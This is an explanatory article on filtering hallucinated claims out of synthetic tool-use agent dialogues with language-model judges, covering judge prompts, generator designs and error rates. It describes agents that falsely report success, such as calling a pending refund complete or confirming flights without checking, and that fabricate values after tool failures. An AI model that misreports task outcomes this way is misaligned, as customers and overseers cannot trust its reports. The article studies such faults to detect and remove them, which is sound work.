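# Using language models as judges to filter hallucinated claims out of synthetic agent dialogues

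## What does the filter look for in a synthetic agent dialogue?

A large language model is a program that generates text. Developers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are software functions that look up an order, search a calendar or issue a refund. An agent dialogue, which many papers call a trajectory, is a conversation in which an agent answers a user and can call tools. To train agents, developers rely heavily on synthetic dialogues, which are written by other language models. These often contain hallucinations, meaning facts, amounts and results that nothing in the dialogue supports. A common remedy is to have another language model, the judge, check each dialogue against stated criteria so that developers can reject the faulty ones before training.

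OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks tool use into five steps. An application sends the model a request and a list of available tools. The model answers with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, with its name and arguments (the values the function needs). The application runs the function, then sends back the tool response, which is the data the function returned. The model then either writes its reply or makes another call. Because the model cannot query the order database itself, whatever it learns about a particular order reaches it as text in the dialogue, which a judge can also read.

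Tools in synthetic data are often simulated, meaning that a language model generates their responses instead of a real application.

### From generator to training set

Developers synthesise these dialogues mainly because the alternatives are slow to produce or hard to obtain. In *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, a PayPal paper, Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026) estimate that human annotators produce 10 to 40 examples an hour, most of which fail quality review. At that rate, writing 10,000 examples takes 250 to 1,000 hours, before the failed ones are discarded. Real customer logs are plentiful, but developers would first have to remove personal details and payment credentials. Public collections are small. *BFCL V3*, a widely used benchmark of function calling, has only 800 multi-turn samples. *RODS* (2026) cites this figure to illustrate the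 cost of annotating and validating such data.

A synthetic example must also be a whole conversation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the generator (the model or pipeline that writes the data) must produce the intermediate tool calls and simulated responses as well as the final answer. The generator can invent details in any of these.

*Unlocking Implicit Experience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a full pipeline from web text to training data. A generator read a how-to text from a web corpus and wrote, in a single pass, the rules for the assistant, the user's requests, the assistant's messages and the tool responses. A second pass made the conversation harder. A program then checked the structure, such as whether each call named an existing tool and whether its arguments had the right types. These checks removed about 30% of the dialogues. A judge looked for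 hallucinations and removed about 10%. The roughly 10,000 dialogues that passed both stages became training data.

The rejection rule determines, from the judge's verdicts or scores, whether a dialogue is kept, repaired or dropped. Recall and the false rejection rate describe how well the whole filter works. Recall is the share of faulty dialogues that the filter rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound dialogues that it rejects.

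The surviving dialogues go into supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of a model to reproduce the assistant's messages in the examples. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a project that trained on 30,395 such examples, gives the quantity that training minimises:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{i \in A(z)} \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid z_{<i})\Big]$$

Here *z* is one dialogue, split into small pieces of text called tokens, and *A(z)* is the set of positions that the assistant wrote. The term inside the sum is the log probability that the model, with parameters *θ*, gives each assistant token based on everything before it. User messages and tool responses serve as context but add nothing to the sum. Excluding parts of a dialogue this way is called loss masking. Training makes whatever the assistant wrote more probable, whether it is sound or invented, so the filter mainly checks the assistant's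 own messages and calls.

### A refund dialogue and its faults

Suppose a generator writes a conversation in which a user asks for a refund and gives only an order number. Before calling the refund tool, the assistant tells the user they will receive "$84.50 within three days". It then calls the tool with an email address that nobody supplied. The tool response lists two items, at $31.50 and $47.70, with the status "pending". In its last message, the assistant correctly totals the items at $79.20, but it also says that the refund is complete and that the account now has a store credit. No tool response mentions a credit, and the assistant's instructions give no timetable for refunds.

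Read quickly, this looks like decent customer service. Set against the record, most of it fails.

| What the assistant wrote | Label | What the dialogue held at that point |
|---|---|---|
| "within three days" | Unsupported fact | No instruction or message gives a timetable |
| $84.50 | Invented number | No price has appeared |
| The promise of that sum, before the call | Premature result | The refund tool has not run |
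| The email address | Invented argument | The user gave only an order number |
| $79.20 | Supported | $31.50 + $47.70 |
| The refund is complete | False report of success | The status is "pending" |
| The store credit | Unsupported fact | No tool response mentions one |

These labels depend on whether a claim is supported, meaning that it follows from the instructions, user messages or tool responses that came before it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which an agent hallucinates when its actions are unfaithful to its task instructions, the interaction history or what it currently observes.

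A claim can follow from the tool response without appearing in it. The figure $79.20 occurs nowhere in the tool response, so a program that searched for exact matches would flag it, but anyone can derive it by adding the two prices. In the prompt that Xu and colleagues gave their judge, a tool call is at fault when its argument values are "not provided or reasonably derivable from the dialogue context". If we apply the same standard to the reply, the total passes, but the email address fails because nobody could derive it from an order number.

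"Reasonably" leaves room for dispute, though. The prices support $79.20 as the total of the two items, but whether the customer gets that amount back depends on the shop's rules. The test refund desk in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) charges a restocking fee on some orders, so the sum of the prices is the wrong refund for those orders. A judge that accepts derived figures has to check both the arithmetic and what the figure is supposed to represent.

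The "came before" half of the definition matters even when a claim turns out to be true. If the tool had returned prices adding up to exactly $84.50, the assistant's opening promise would have been correct, but it would still be a premature result, which is an outcome stated as fact before the tool that would establish it has run. A message such as "I'll check what the refund comes to" is acceptable because it announces a step and asserts no outcome. Deployed agents also make this mistake. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent on a travel-booking task that clicked an element on a page, skipped the snapshot that would have shown the result, and wrote "Perfect!". It then acted on the unchecked outcome by creating two real calendar events that marked the flights as confirmed.

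The definition deliberately excludes the assistant's own earlier statements. If they counted as evidence, the assistant could say $84.50 once and then cite that statement as support for repeating it. The judge prompt in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, similarly treats tool results and database changes as trusted evidence, but not an agent's claim that it has finished a task.

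An invented argument is a value in a tool call that was neither given in the dialogue nor derivable from it. The user may never see it, because it appears in the call and not in the reply. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns developers about a mild case, in which a model asked "What's the weather?" without a location may fill in New York. *SAP* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that a legitimate value usually comes from the starting state of the environment, an earlier tool response or an earlier user message. The email address in the refund dialogue comes from none of these.

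The last message contains the most serious fault, because it tells the customer to stop waiting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and gives the example of an airline agent that reports a processed refund of $686 when the database has no record of one. Advani examined 1,730 failed runs on a customer-service benchmark, by agents built on eight model families, and classed 616 as false successes. A pending refund is less serious than a missing record because it may still go through, but the assistant had no grounds for calling it "complete".

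A false report of success can be hard to distinguish from an unsupported fact. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable boundary. An agent that quotes a hotel at $90 when the tool returned $120, or makes up an address after a lookup failed, gets an external fact wrong. An agent that tells the user an email went out when the email tool reported a failure misreports the state of its own task. By that rule, "complete" is an error about state and the store credit is an error of fact.

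*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) classifies faulty replies differently, by whether they contradict the tool response, add content it does not support, refer to an action that no available tool can perform, or omit something the user needed. The credit could fit the second or third category, depending on which tools the shop has. A filter that tests only for support will not catch omissions. If the assistant had given the total but left out "pending", every sentence in its last message could have been supported, and the customer might still have been misled.

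Code can find some of these faults without a judge. Mohammadi's rule checker, which traces values through the record, caught all 50 runs in which he had planted an invented product code, but none of the 50 in which he had added an invented promise to the reply, because its rules don't apply to prose. Everything in the refund dialogue except the email address is prose, so a language model is an appealing way to check it.

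A general question about quality is also not enough, because a dialogue can solve the customer's problem and still contain invented claims. Khedar and colleagues used a judge that scored eight separate criteria, two of them about hallucination. Scores on those two had a correlation of only about 0.21 with the score for achieving the user's goal.

### Support is not truth

A claim is supported if the text before it gives evidence for it, and true if it matches the world. Supported claims are usually true, but a claim can have one property without the other.

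A claim can be true even though nothing in the dialogue supports it. This would happen if the "three days" matched the policy of a real shop, which the generator had absorbed from its training data. Researchers on automatic summarisation met this case early. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) found that much of the content that could not be inferred from the source text was nonetheless correct. A true claim can even contradict the source. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a passage states that water has a smell, and a summary that calls water odourless counts as a hallucination.

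The reverse case, where a claim is supported but false, matters more for synthetic data. If a simulated weather tool returns 25 degrees for Paris on a freezing day, an assistant that repeats the figure is wrong about Paris, even though the tool response fully supports the claim. The refund can't be checked against the real world at all, because the order for the two items is invented. The $79.20 is correct only in the sense that it agrees with the tool response.

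A simulated tool can also hide a bad call. At Mohammadi's refund desk, real code answers each call, so a made-up product code fails its lookup and leaves an error in the record. A language model playing the tool may instead accept the invented email address and return a plausible order. The tool's response then supports every figure the assistant copies from it, even though the call was faulty. The judge therefore has to check the call and the assistant's reply separately.

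Filters usually test whether the dialogue supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true, because the judge can check support using only the dialogue. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) points out that judging truth takes an authority outside the model, which is hard to define and sometimes controversial, whereas consistency with the input can be checked against the input itself. No outside authority could exist for a simulated refund. Support is also closer to the behaviour that developers want. A deployed refund agent will handle orders that were not in any training data, so it has to take the amount from the tool response, and training on a correct guess doesn't teach it to do that.

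Requiring support from the dialogue makes the filter somewhat strict, because it will also flag harmless background, such as a remark that banks take a few days to post a refund. Bang and colleagues count a model's training data as a legitimate source, so they do not treat a true fact recalled from training as a hallucination, but a judge cannot search the generator's training data. Cao and colleagues thought that such additions could make a summary more useful. The definition of support does not settle how much common knowledge to allow, so whoever writes the judge's prompt has to decide.

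Some pipelines can check whether a claim is false, as well as whether it is supported. Khedar and colleagues keep a structured record of the simulated shop or bank. A fact can enter the record only from the original scenario or through a tool call authorized to make changes. A filter can use this record to show that "the refund is complete" is false as well as unsupported, but only within the world the developers made up.

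## Why do generated dialogues contain unsupported claims, and what can the generator prevent?

A generator tends to invent a detail when the dialogue needs one and nothing earlier supplies it. In the refund dialogue, the tool required an email address, the user had given none, and the generator filled the field anyway. Developers can prevent many of these inventions during generation, which leaves fewer for a judge to find.

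### Where the gaps come from

Many pipelines ask one model to write a whole dialogue, or the whole plan for it, in a single pass. The model writes the tool call, the tool response and the reply as one continuous text, without any tool being run. Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues (2026), in *ToolWeave*, blame this practice for many invented tool-call arguments. The model has to work out as it writes where each value comes from and which result feeds which call, and it often puts in a value that neither the user nor an earlier tool response gave.

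Vague plans also cause errors. ToolFlow, an earlier method, plans a dialogue only as a series of abstract steps. In one dialogue that Khandelwal and colleagues generated with it, a user asks the assistant to register the boundary of a field. The assistant says it is doing so but never calls the tool. A tool response appears anyway, with a boundary number and the status "defined", and the assistant reports success. A judge that compared only the assistant's report with the tool response would pass it, because the two agree. A simple program could catch the error by checking that each tool response follows a call.

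Simulated tools are another source of invented facts. When a language model simulates a tool from a prompt alone, it may return a plausible account or transaction that the scenario never contained. Khedar and colleagues call this the dominant failure of such simulations, but they give no rate for it. Later turns build on earlier tool responses, so one invented record can spread through the rest of the conversation. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), which trains small agents against simulated tools, also found that the same call could lead to different results in different runs, and added a small lookup table for each task to make the results more consistent.

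Unsupported claims sometimes start with a flawed scenario. Khedar and colleagues describe a user who wants to dispute a charge when the simulated bank has no matching transaction. If the generator goes ahead, either the tool has to return a made-up charge or the assistant has to talk as though the charge existed. The resulting dialogue reads well, but training on it teaches a model to hallucinate.

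### When a tool returns nothing usable

A tool can also run correctly and return nothing that answers the question. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what models do next, using 1,024 questions about 16 fictional internal systems, such as banking, inventory and medical results. Each question asked for an exact value, such as an account balance, that only the tool could supply. The model had to call the tool, and every call returned the same unusable response.

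The researchers used eight types of failure equally often. In two of them, a server error and a timeout, the response carried the status "error". The other six were silent failures, in which the status was "ok" but the value was redacted, corrupted, out of date, missing, cut off or in the wrong structure. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the replies, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro judged them. A reply counted as dishonest if it presented a value without any warning, or if it declined with a false excuse, such as "I am not able to access account balances" when the assistant had a tool for accessing them.

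The main analysis covers the 688 questions that fell within the tool's stated purpose. For the other 336, an assistant could truthfully have blamed the tool's limits. Under a typical instruction to base the answer on the tool's value, 97 replies (14.10%) were dishonest, and all but one of them presented a value. Without the instruction, the rate was 10.17%. The prompts that ship with three popular agent frameworks gave rates from 12.06% to 24.67%, although two of those three rates come from a simpler test in which the model could not retry.

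The type of failure mattered far more than the prompt, as these rates under the typical instruction show:

| What the tool returned | Status shown | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Redacted value | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Wrong structure | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
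| Response cut off | ok | 3.5% |

Each row covers 86 replies. The average is 18.8% across the six silent types and zero across the two signalled ones. The model did worst when some text appeared in place of the value, and much better when the value was plainly absent.

These rates cover more than unsupported claims, because Sethi and colleagues also count replies that repeat damaged text, such as a balance of "#Zx!!". A judge that looks only for support might accept such a reply, since the string does appear in the tool response. The breakdown by failure type also comes from a single model, which is now an older one. Sethi and colleagues tested three other models under fewer conditions, and the typical instruction again raised the fabrication rate. The smaller models fabricated more. The judge's labels matched a human annotator's on 94.4% of the relevant replies, but the whole validation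 sample had only 30 replies.

The contrast suggests an easy precaution. Developers who generate data write the instructions for their simulated tools, so they can require every failure to carry an error status. Sethi and colleagues propose something similar for real tools but did not test it. They did test telling the assistant, in its prompt, to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. The dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 replies improving and one getting worse. An instruction to check the tool's response, without naming a failure state, left the rate at 6.54%. Giving the model something acceptable to write instead of an answer seems to help a great deal.

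A generator could use the same line while writing and delete the line before training. The experiment did not measure how often the model would declare failure with that line present when the tool had worked, because every tool response in the experiment was unusable.

### How common are the faults?

Khandelwal and colleagues sampled 200 dialogues each from ToolDial, ToolFlow and their own ToolWeave data. A dialogue with several kinds of fault is counted in several rows.

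| Share of dialogues with | ToolWeave | ToolDial | ToolFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented tool name | 0.0% | 30.5% | 5.0% |
| An invented argument name | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| A hallucinated argument value | 20.0% | 4.5% | 46.5% |
| A hallucination in the assistant's text | 0.0% | 24.5% | 75.5% |
| None of these | 80.0% | 46.5% | 16.5% |

The differences are large enough that a single "hallucination rate for synthetic dialogues" would mean little. The most common error in ToolDial is calling tools that do not exist, which a program can catch by checking tool names against a list, whereas most errors in ToolFlow are in the prose.

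ToolWeave's own developers made the comparison, and they do not state who or what labelled the dialogues. The ToolDial dialogues came from its public dataset, but the ToolFlow ones came from a reconstruction that used the published prompts with a different model, GPT-5-mini. The paper's introduction puts hallucinated arguments in earlier data at about 53%, which is hard to reconcile with the table's 46.5% for ToolFlow values and at most 8% for ToolDial's names and values together. The 53% figure may come from the share of ToolDial dialogues with a fault of any kind, which is 53.5%.

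Older datasets had the same problem. *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen et al., 2024) audited two that were used to train many early tool-using models. ToolBench had about 125,000 examples built on real web services, and ToolAlpaca had about 4,200 built on synthetic ones. GPT-3.5 checked each example against six criteria. Three were whether the user's request gave the necessary details, was coherent and could be met with the available tools. The other three were whether the tool calls had the right argument values, covered the whole request and avoided unnecessary steps.

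The model flagged wrong or missing argument values in 47.9% of ToolBench examples and 33.1% of ToolAlpaca examples. Across all six criteria, it flagged 84.0% and 44.8%. These broader figures include calls that were only redundant, so the argument figures better reflect unsupported claims.

Many of these faults began with the request. In one example, the user asks for the weather in "a specific location" without naming it, and the call fills in San Francisco. About a fifth of ToolBench requests lacked a necessary detail, according to the same automated check. Calling real web services did not prevent these errors, because they were already in what the generator sent.

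GPT-3.5 made mistakes of its own, and the researchers measured them against 50 hand-labelled examples from each dataset. For argument values in ToolBench, 63% of its flags were correct and it found 92% of the real errors. In ToolAlpaca the figures were 74% and 80%. We can use them to correct the rates roughly, by multiplying the flagged share by the first figure and dividing by the second:

$$47.9\% \times \frac{0.63}{0.92} \approx 33\%, \qquad 33.1\% \times \frac{0.74}{0.80} \approx 31\%$$

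These estimates are loose because there are so few labels, but they suggest that about a third of the examples in each dataset had a faulty argument, and that much of the apparent gap between the datasets came from the checker.

### Keeping a record of the simulated world

StateGen, a PayPal system by Khedar and colleagues, uses one language model to play the user, another as the agent and a third to play the tools. It tries to stop the simulated tools from inventing records by adding a state manager, a separate language model that keeps a structured record of what exists in the simulated business. A judge scores the finished conversation.

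The record starts as *S₀*, the facts about the business that the scenario supplies, such as balances and past transactions. At step *t* the agent makes a tool call *aₜ*, and two things happen in turn:

$$r_t \sim \text{LLM}_{\text{tool}}(T_{\text{name}},\, S_{t-1},\, a_t)$$

$$S_t = \text{LLM}_{\text{state}}(S_{t-1},\, a_t,\, r_t)$$

In the first line, the model simulating the tool generates a response *rₜ* from the tool's description *T*, the current record and the call. In the second, the state manager writes a new record from the current record, the call and the response. The next tool call starts from the new record.

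A fact may enter the record only from *S₀* or through a tool call authorized to make changes, so looking up the order in the refund scenario cannot add a store credit. A call to the refund tool can add a pending refund, and any later lookup should show that refund as pending. If the agent sends an email address that matches no customer, the simulated tool should return an error.

Some agents pass work to more specialised agents, such as one for disputes and one for finance. StateGen treats the specialised agents as tools that share the same record, so they do not give the customer conflicting accounts of the same payment.

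None of this helps if the starting facts conflict, so StateGen checks each scenario before using it. A program checks that whatever the user's facts refer to exists in the business's facts, and applies rules for particular requests, such as requiring at least one transaction in any dispute. One or more language models then answer six questions about the scenario, including whether the user's goal is achievable and whether amounts and identifiers agree. StateGen uses only scenarios without serious findings. Catching faults at this stage saves work, since one bad scenario can produce many bad conversations.

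Khedar and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the state manager eliminates the main class of tool-call hallucinations "by construction". The rule about new facts is an instruction in the state manager's prompt, and no code enforces it. The published procedure also has no step that rejects a tool response for contradicting the record. If the simulated tool invents a store credit, the state manager may correctly leave it out of the record, but the response still goes into the dialogue.

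### Does the state manager work?

The evidence for StateGen comes from its judge, which scored 64,698 conversations from 1 to 10 on eight criteria. On the two hallucination criteria, a high score means little hallucination. The conversations include a mixed corpus of 49,331 and two customer relationship management (CRM) sets, one of 12,224 for training and a "golden" set of 3,143 for testing. The golden set is built from 20 scenarios that do not appear in the training set.

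| Criterion (mean score) | Mixed | CRM training | CRM golden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal achievement | 5.52 | 5.26 | 4.38 |
| Tool usage | 6.79 | 5.13 | 4.29 |
| Tool-call hallucination | 9.66 | 8.62 | 7.93 |
| Reasoning quality | 6.12 | 5.95 | 5.06 |
| Reasoning hallucination | 9.11 | 7.59 | 6.43 |
| Communication | 6.37 | 7.61 | 7.20 |
| Consistency | 8.47 | – | – |
| Error handling | 6.13 | – | – |

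(The CRM project replaced the last two criteria with rules specific to its business.)

The 9.66 highlighted in the paper's abstract is an average score, not the share of conversations without a hallucination. It does imply that at most about 7% of conversations scored 5 or less. The golden set's 7.93 is much less reassuring, since by the same arithmetic up to 41% could have scored that low. The golden scenarios may be harder, as scores on every criterion are lower there. But if a mechanism ruled out these hallucinations by construction, its results should not depend so much on the scenario.

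A more basic problem is that the score measures whether the *agent* invented tool calls, parameters or results, while the state manager is meant to keep the *simulated tools* consistent with the record. The judge receives the transcript and the expected final state, but not the record as it stood at each step, so it cannot directly check whether a mid-conversation tool response matched the record. A simulated tool could return a transaction that isn't in the record, the agent could report it accurately, and the conversation could still score 10.

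Khedar and colleagues also report no run without the state manager, so the score of 9.66 has no baseline. A capable agent might have scored nearly as well without it. They acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the judge against human ratings, and they plan to collect one or two thousand.

The state manager is itself a language model, and the paper concedes that complicated updates may introduce subtle inconsistencies. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well language models make such updates. It gave seven models the current state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's code, asked for the tool's response and the new state, and compared the answers with what the code actually did on 400 cases.

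When the state didn't need to change, the models got it right at least 97.5% of the time, but accuracy fell sharply when it did. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced exactly the right state in 22% of cases with one or two changes, 8.5% with three to six, and 4% with seven to twelve. Its visible responses were much more accurate, with 76.5% matching exactly in the cases with three to six changes. The agent therefore usually got a correct reply even though the underlying state was usually wrong, and the error might not appear until a later call.

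Exact matching is a strict test because a single wrong field fails the whole state, and some values, such as the system clock time, may not be recoverable from what the model saw. On the other hand, the models had the tool's code, whereas StateGen's state manager works from the record, the call and the response. I would not read 8.5% as an estimate of StateGen's accuracy, but it is a good reason to test the record directly.

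A real database avoids the problem because code performs the updates. *Agent World Model* (2026) uses one, with a language model writing the environment and its starting records in advance. This approach requires more engineering, since one environment may need over 3,000 lines of code. Generated code also has bugs, and the project still encountered incomplete updates and failed executions. Khedar and colleagues are looking into a hybrid that would use ordinary code for structured operations.

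### Giving every argument a source

An agent can still send a made-up value when the record is consistent. SAP, the method of Tian and colleagues, addresses this by planning each argument's source before choosing its value. The plan tags every required argument with one of four sources: the starting state of the environment, an earlier tool response, an earlier user message, or a new value that the user introduces in the current turn. A fifth tag, "fallback", records that the planned source turned out to be unusable.

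SAP then builds the dialogue in this order:

1. A planning model drafts the sequence of turns, with the tools for each turn and a tag for each argument. A program rejects any draft whose first turn relies on an earlier response or message, which was the commonest mistake.
2. A second model fills in the values one call at a time and notes the source of each.
3. Real code runs each call immediately. If it fails, the model sees the error and retries that call alone.
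4. Once the calls are settled, a third model writes the users' messages and any text replies from the assistant.

Because the messages are written last, SAP has to choose a value from "an earlier user message" before that message exists. It runs the call with that value and adds the value to a list of things the earlier message must mention. A program later checks that the message mentions it. In the refund dialogue, the email address would have gone on that list, and the user's opening request would have had to include it.

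Running the calls catches mistakes that tags alone would miss. In one of the paper's examples, a search returns no usable recipient for a message. With the fallback, SAP takes the user number USR005 from the starting state and sends the message successfully. Without the fallback, the model supplies USR009, which does not exist, and the message fails, though a simulated tool might well have accepted that number.

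Tian and colleagues compared four planning models on the same 500 drafts and found that the planned source was unusable for 2.02% to 4.82% of arguments, depending on the model. In a separate test, removing the planned sequence while keeping the tags raised the fallback rate from 2.06% to 15.75% and lowered the share of dialogues that passed execution from 89% to 50%. Removing only the tags raised the pass rate to 92% but cut the share of arguments taken from earlier tool responses from 29.5% to zero. Those dialogues ran without errors because they no longer required the agent to carry information forward, so a filter that checked only whether calls succeeded would have kept more of them than of the full system's dialogues.

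SAP needs a working backend for every domain, and each validated dialogue cost about $0.49 in model usage, or roughly $4,400 for the 9,000 in the released set.

ToolWeave plans arguments in a similar way but simulates its tools. For each part of the conversation, the planner lists the inputs that the tools need and removes those that earlier tools will return, leaving the rest for the user to supply. It randomly picks some of these for the user to leave out at first, then adds a question from the assistant and the user's answer. The plan therefore gives a source for each argument. In a customer-support example, the call that fetches a ticket's details must use the number that the ticket-creation tool returned. Separate models then write the turns, using the plan and a memory of the values so far.

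The plan guides these models, but they do not always follow it. In that same example, the user is supposed to give a customer number first and describe the problem when asked, but the finished dialogue harmlessly reverses the order. Planning also did not prevent the assistant from later adding a filter for "medium" urgency to its ticket search. The plan does not contain this filter, which may be a default setting. The ticket has high priority, but the simulated tool finds it anyway, so the search result does not reveal the stray value.

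This may help explain why 20% of the sampled ToolWeave dialogues still had a faulty value. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example in which the user asks to charge $201.40 and the call records 20140, which would be right only if the tool took amounts in cents. The value came from the user's request but was distorted in the call.

Another option is to let a model propose tool calls freely and have ordinary code check them afterwards. *Heard Enough to Act* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for spoken conversations, to mark the earliest moment at which an assistant had heard enough to call a tool. The proposed calls went through three deterministic gates. The first discarded calls to unknown tools and calls with malformed arguments. The second identified arguments that the transcript did not support or that the user later corrected. The third repaired the argument or delayed the call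 until the user had said what it needed. The gates reduced 140,595 proposals to 78,193 and then to 53,492, or 38% of the original number.

Such checks take little compute and give the same answer every time. They probably suit this corpus unusually well, because Peng and colleagues filled in names, dates and similar details from a controlled list and so knew what to look for. An argument that requires a calculation or a loose paraphrase is harder to check with code.

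### What is left for a judge?

Some faults in the tool data will get past the judge. A judge can detect two tool responses that contradict each other, or an amount that has lost its decimal point. But if a simulated tool makes up a record and its later responses are consistent with that record, the judge can't detect the fabrication from the transcript alone.

Most of the unsupported claims that remain are in the assistant's prose. SAP's tags cover only the arguments of tool calls, although its prompt for text replies forbids claims of success that no tool message proves. The gates in *Heard Enough to Act* check only tool calls. StateGen would keep the refund "pending" in its record, but the assistant could still tell the customer it was complete. None of these methods would reliably stop the assistant from promising the money "within three days". The status line that worked well for Sethi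 and colleagues also covers only part of the reply. Some replies correctly declared that retrieval had failed but then gave a false reason for the failure.

ToolWeave comes closest to controlling the prose, since its plan lists the tool results that each reply should summarise. It reports no text hallucinations in its 200 dialogues. But the plan does not forbid the writer from adding anything else. In the support example, the assistant tells the customer that "our support team is working to resolve it as quickly as possible". Nothing up to that point in the dialogue shows that anyone has started work. The search result gives no status for the ticket, and the earlier tool responses list it only as open. A customer might reasonably decide to wait because of this claim, though many readers would excuse it as politeness.

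## How is a judge told to find unsupported facts and invented numbers?

A judge looks for whatever its prompt describes, so the same model can find different faults under two prompts that both target "hallucinations". Xu and colleagues are among the few teams to publish in full the judge prompt they used to filter training data. They wrote it for GEM, their pipeline that turns how-to texts into dialogues.

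### GEM's three criteria

GLM-4.6 writes GEM's dialogues, using tools that the pipeline designs from the steps in each text. A much smaller model, Qwen3-32B, judges the dialogues that pass the format checks. Xu and colleagues justify using the smaller model by arguing that checking a dialogue is far easier than writing one.

The judge reads the whole dialogue and gives a 1 (clean) or a 0 (faulty) on each of three criteria:

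1. Tool calls: every argument value must appear in the dialogue or be reasonably derivable from it.
2. Capabilities: the assistant must not refuse a request that its tools could handle. If the tools can't handle a request, it must explain the limitation instead of going ahead.
3. Context: the assistant must not misquote the user's earlier wishes, contradict established facts in a later summary, or change a value such as a date or count "without new evidence or tool output".

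A fault in any round sets the criterion to 0 for the entire dialogue. This rule is demanding because GEM's dialogues average 46 messages and 16 tool calls. The judge must return only the three digits, without explanation, so a developer can see which criterion a dialogue failed but not where in the dialogue the fault occurred.

The paper's main text says the judge checks that every argument value is explicitly grounded in the dialogue, and does not mention the assistant's prose. The judge's prompt is broader and also accepts derived values, but it still emphasizes tool calls.

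### What do these criteria miss?

None of the three tells the judge to check each statement in the assistant's replies against the tool responses. GEM instructs its generator to maintain "absolute fidelity to tool outputs", but the judge's prompt has no matching criterion.

The judge should still reject the refund dialogue, because nobody supplied the email address in the tool call. Suppose, though, that the user had given that address. The outcome would then depend on the context criterion, and the remaining faults would fare differently:

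- "The refund is complete" contradicts the status "pending", so a judge that treats the tool response as an established fact should give a 0.
- The promised $84.50 later becomes $79.20, which looks inconsistent. But the prompt excuses a changed value when new tool output explains it, and the two prices do explain it.
- The three-day deadline and the store credit contradict nothing. They simply have no source.

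A judge could catch the last two by reading the context criterion broadly, since it opens by mentioning things that are "not true in the dialogue", but its detailed examples all concern contradictions. If the assistant had also reported the status correctly, the dialogue could have scored 1 on every criterion while containing an invented amount, deadline and credit.

Xu and colleagues report how many dialogues the judge removed, but not how many unsupported claims remained in the rest, so it is hard to tell how much this gap matters. The obvious fix is to add a fourth criterion, under which a dialogue would fail if the assistant stated any fact, amount, date or status that no instruction, user message or earlier tool response supports. The judge would still have to check about 23 assistant messages in one reading, since roughly half the messages in a GEM dialogue come from the assistant.

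### Asking a narrower question

A judge's task is easier when it assesses less text at a time. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that give emotional support and can look up things like the weather, nearby places and music. After each assistant message, a judge reads the conversation so far but assesses only that latest message. An invention from an earlier turn counts again only if the assistant repeats it. This method shows which message contains the invention, but a GEM dialogue would need about 23 judge calls instead of one.

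The judge first decides whether the message contains any concrete factual claims. Sympathy and general advice, such as keeping a journal, need no source. It then splits the rest into the smallest possible claims. For example, "Riverside Park is five minutes away and it's sunny until six" contains separate claims about a named place, a distance and the weather. A claim passes only if the user stated it or an earlier tool call returned it. The prompt allows reasonable elaboration, so once a tool has returned a park, the assistant may call it quiet or refer to "a nearby park".

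In a test on 150 replies, human annotators agreed with about 89% of the judge's hallucination flags, although only one annotator labelled each reply. The prompt would need changes for customer service. It does not accept the assistant's own instructions as a source, but a shop would put its refund policy in those instructions. Read literally, the prompt also rejects the correct total of $79.20, because no tool returned that figure.

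Another way is to tell the judge exactly what an invention looks like. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, gave models questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. The simulated tools returned values that differed from the ones a model had probably memorised, which made it easier to see whether the model used the result. One of the two judges followed a decision tree for the questions that required a tool:

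1. Did the model call the expected tool? If not, label the answer as a skipped tool.
2. Does the answer contain structured details, such as statistics, percentages, citations, identifiers or dates, that the tool did not return? If so, label it as fabrication.
3. Does the answer faithfully reflect the returned values? If not, label it as ignoring the result. Otherwise it is correct.

Step 2 comes close to the criterion that GEM lacks, but the order of the steps can lead the judge to choose the wrong label. Suppose a tool returns a share price of $247.83 and the model answers with $180 from memory. The rubric defines this as ignoring the result, but the judge may stop at step 2 because the tool never returned $180. A filter would reject the answer under either label.

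The larger problem is that step 2 compares the answer only with the tool response. That suits Soni's single questions, but in a longer conversation it could flag an order number that the user had typed. It could also miss the claim about store credit, which contains no figure or identifier. To use the tree as a filter, a developer would have to add the other legitimate sources and ask about more than structured details.

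Prompts also define hallucination differently. Ivanov and colleagues tell their judge to flag an unsolicited offer or question when nothing in the tool results or the user's request prompted it. Sui and colleagues tell theirs not to count a suggestion as a hallucination merely because the user didn't ask for it. Used as a filter, the first prompt could remove many dialogues that end with a harmless offer of further help, which the second would keep. Anyone who borrows a prompt should check for decisions like this one.

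### Telling the judge what not to flag

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates voice agents on tasks such as rebooking flights, gives the most detailed exceptions. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, checks whether the agent made up a tool argument, misreported a tool result, broke a policy, acted on an ambiguous request without asking, or stated something with no source. For each of these, the prompt lists examples to flag and examples to leave alone.

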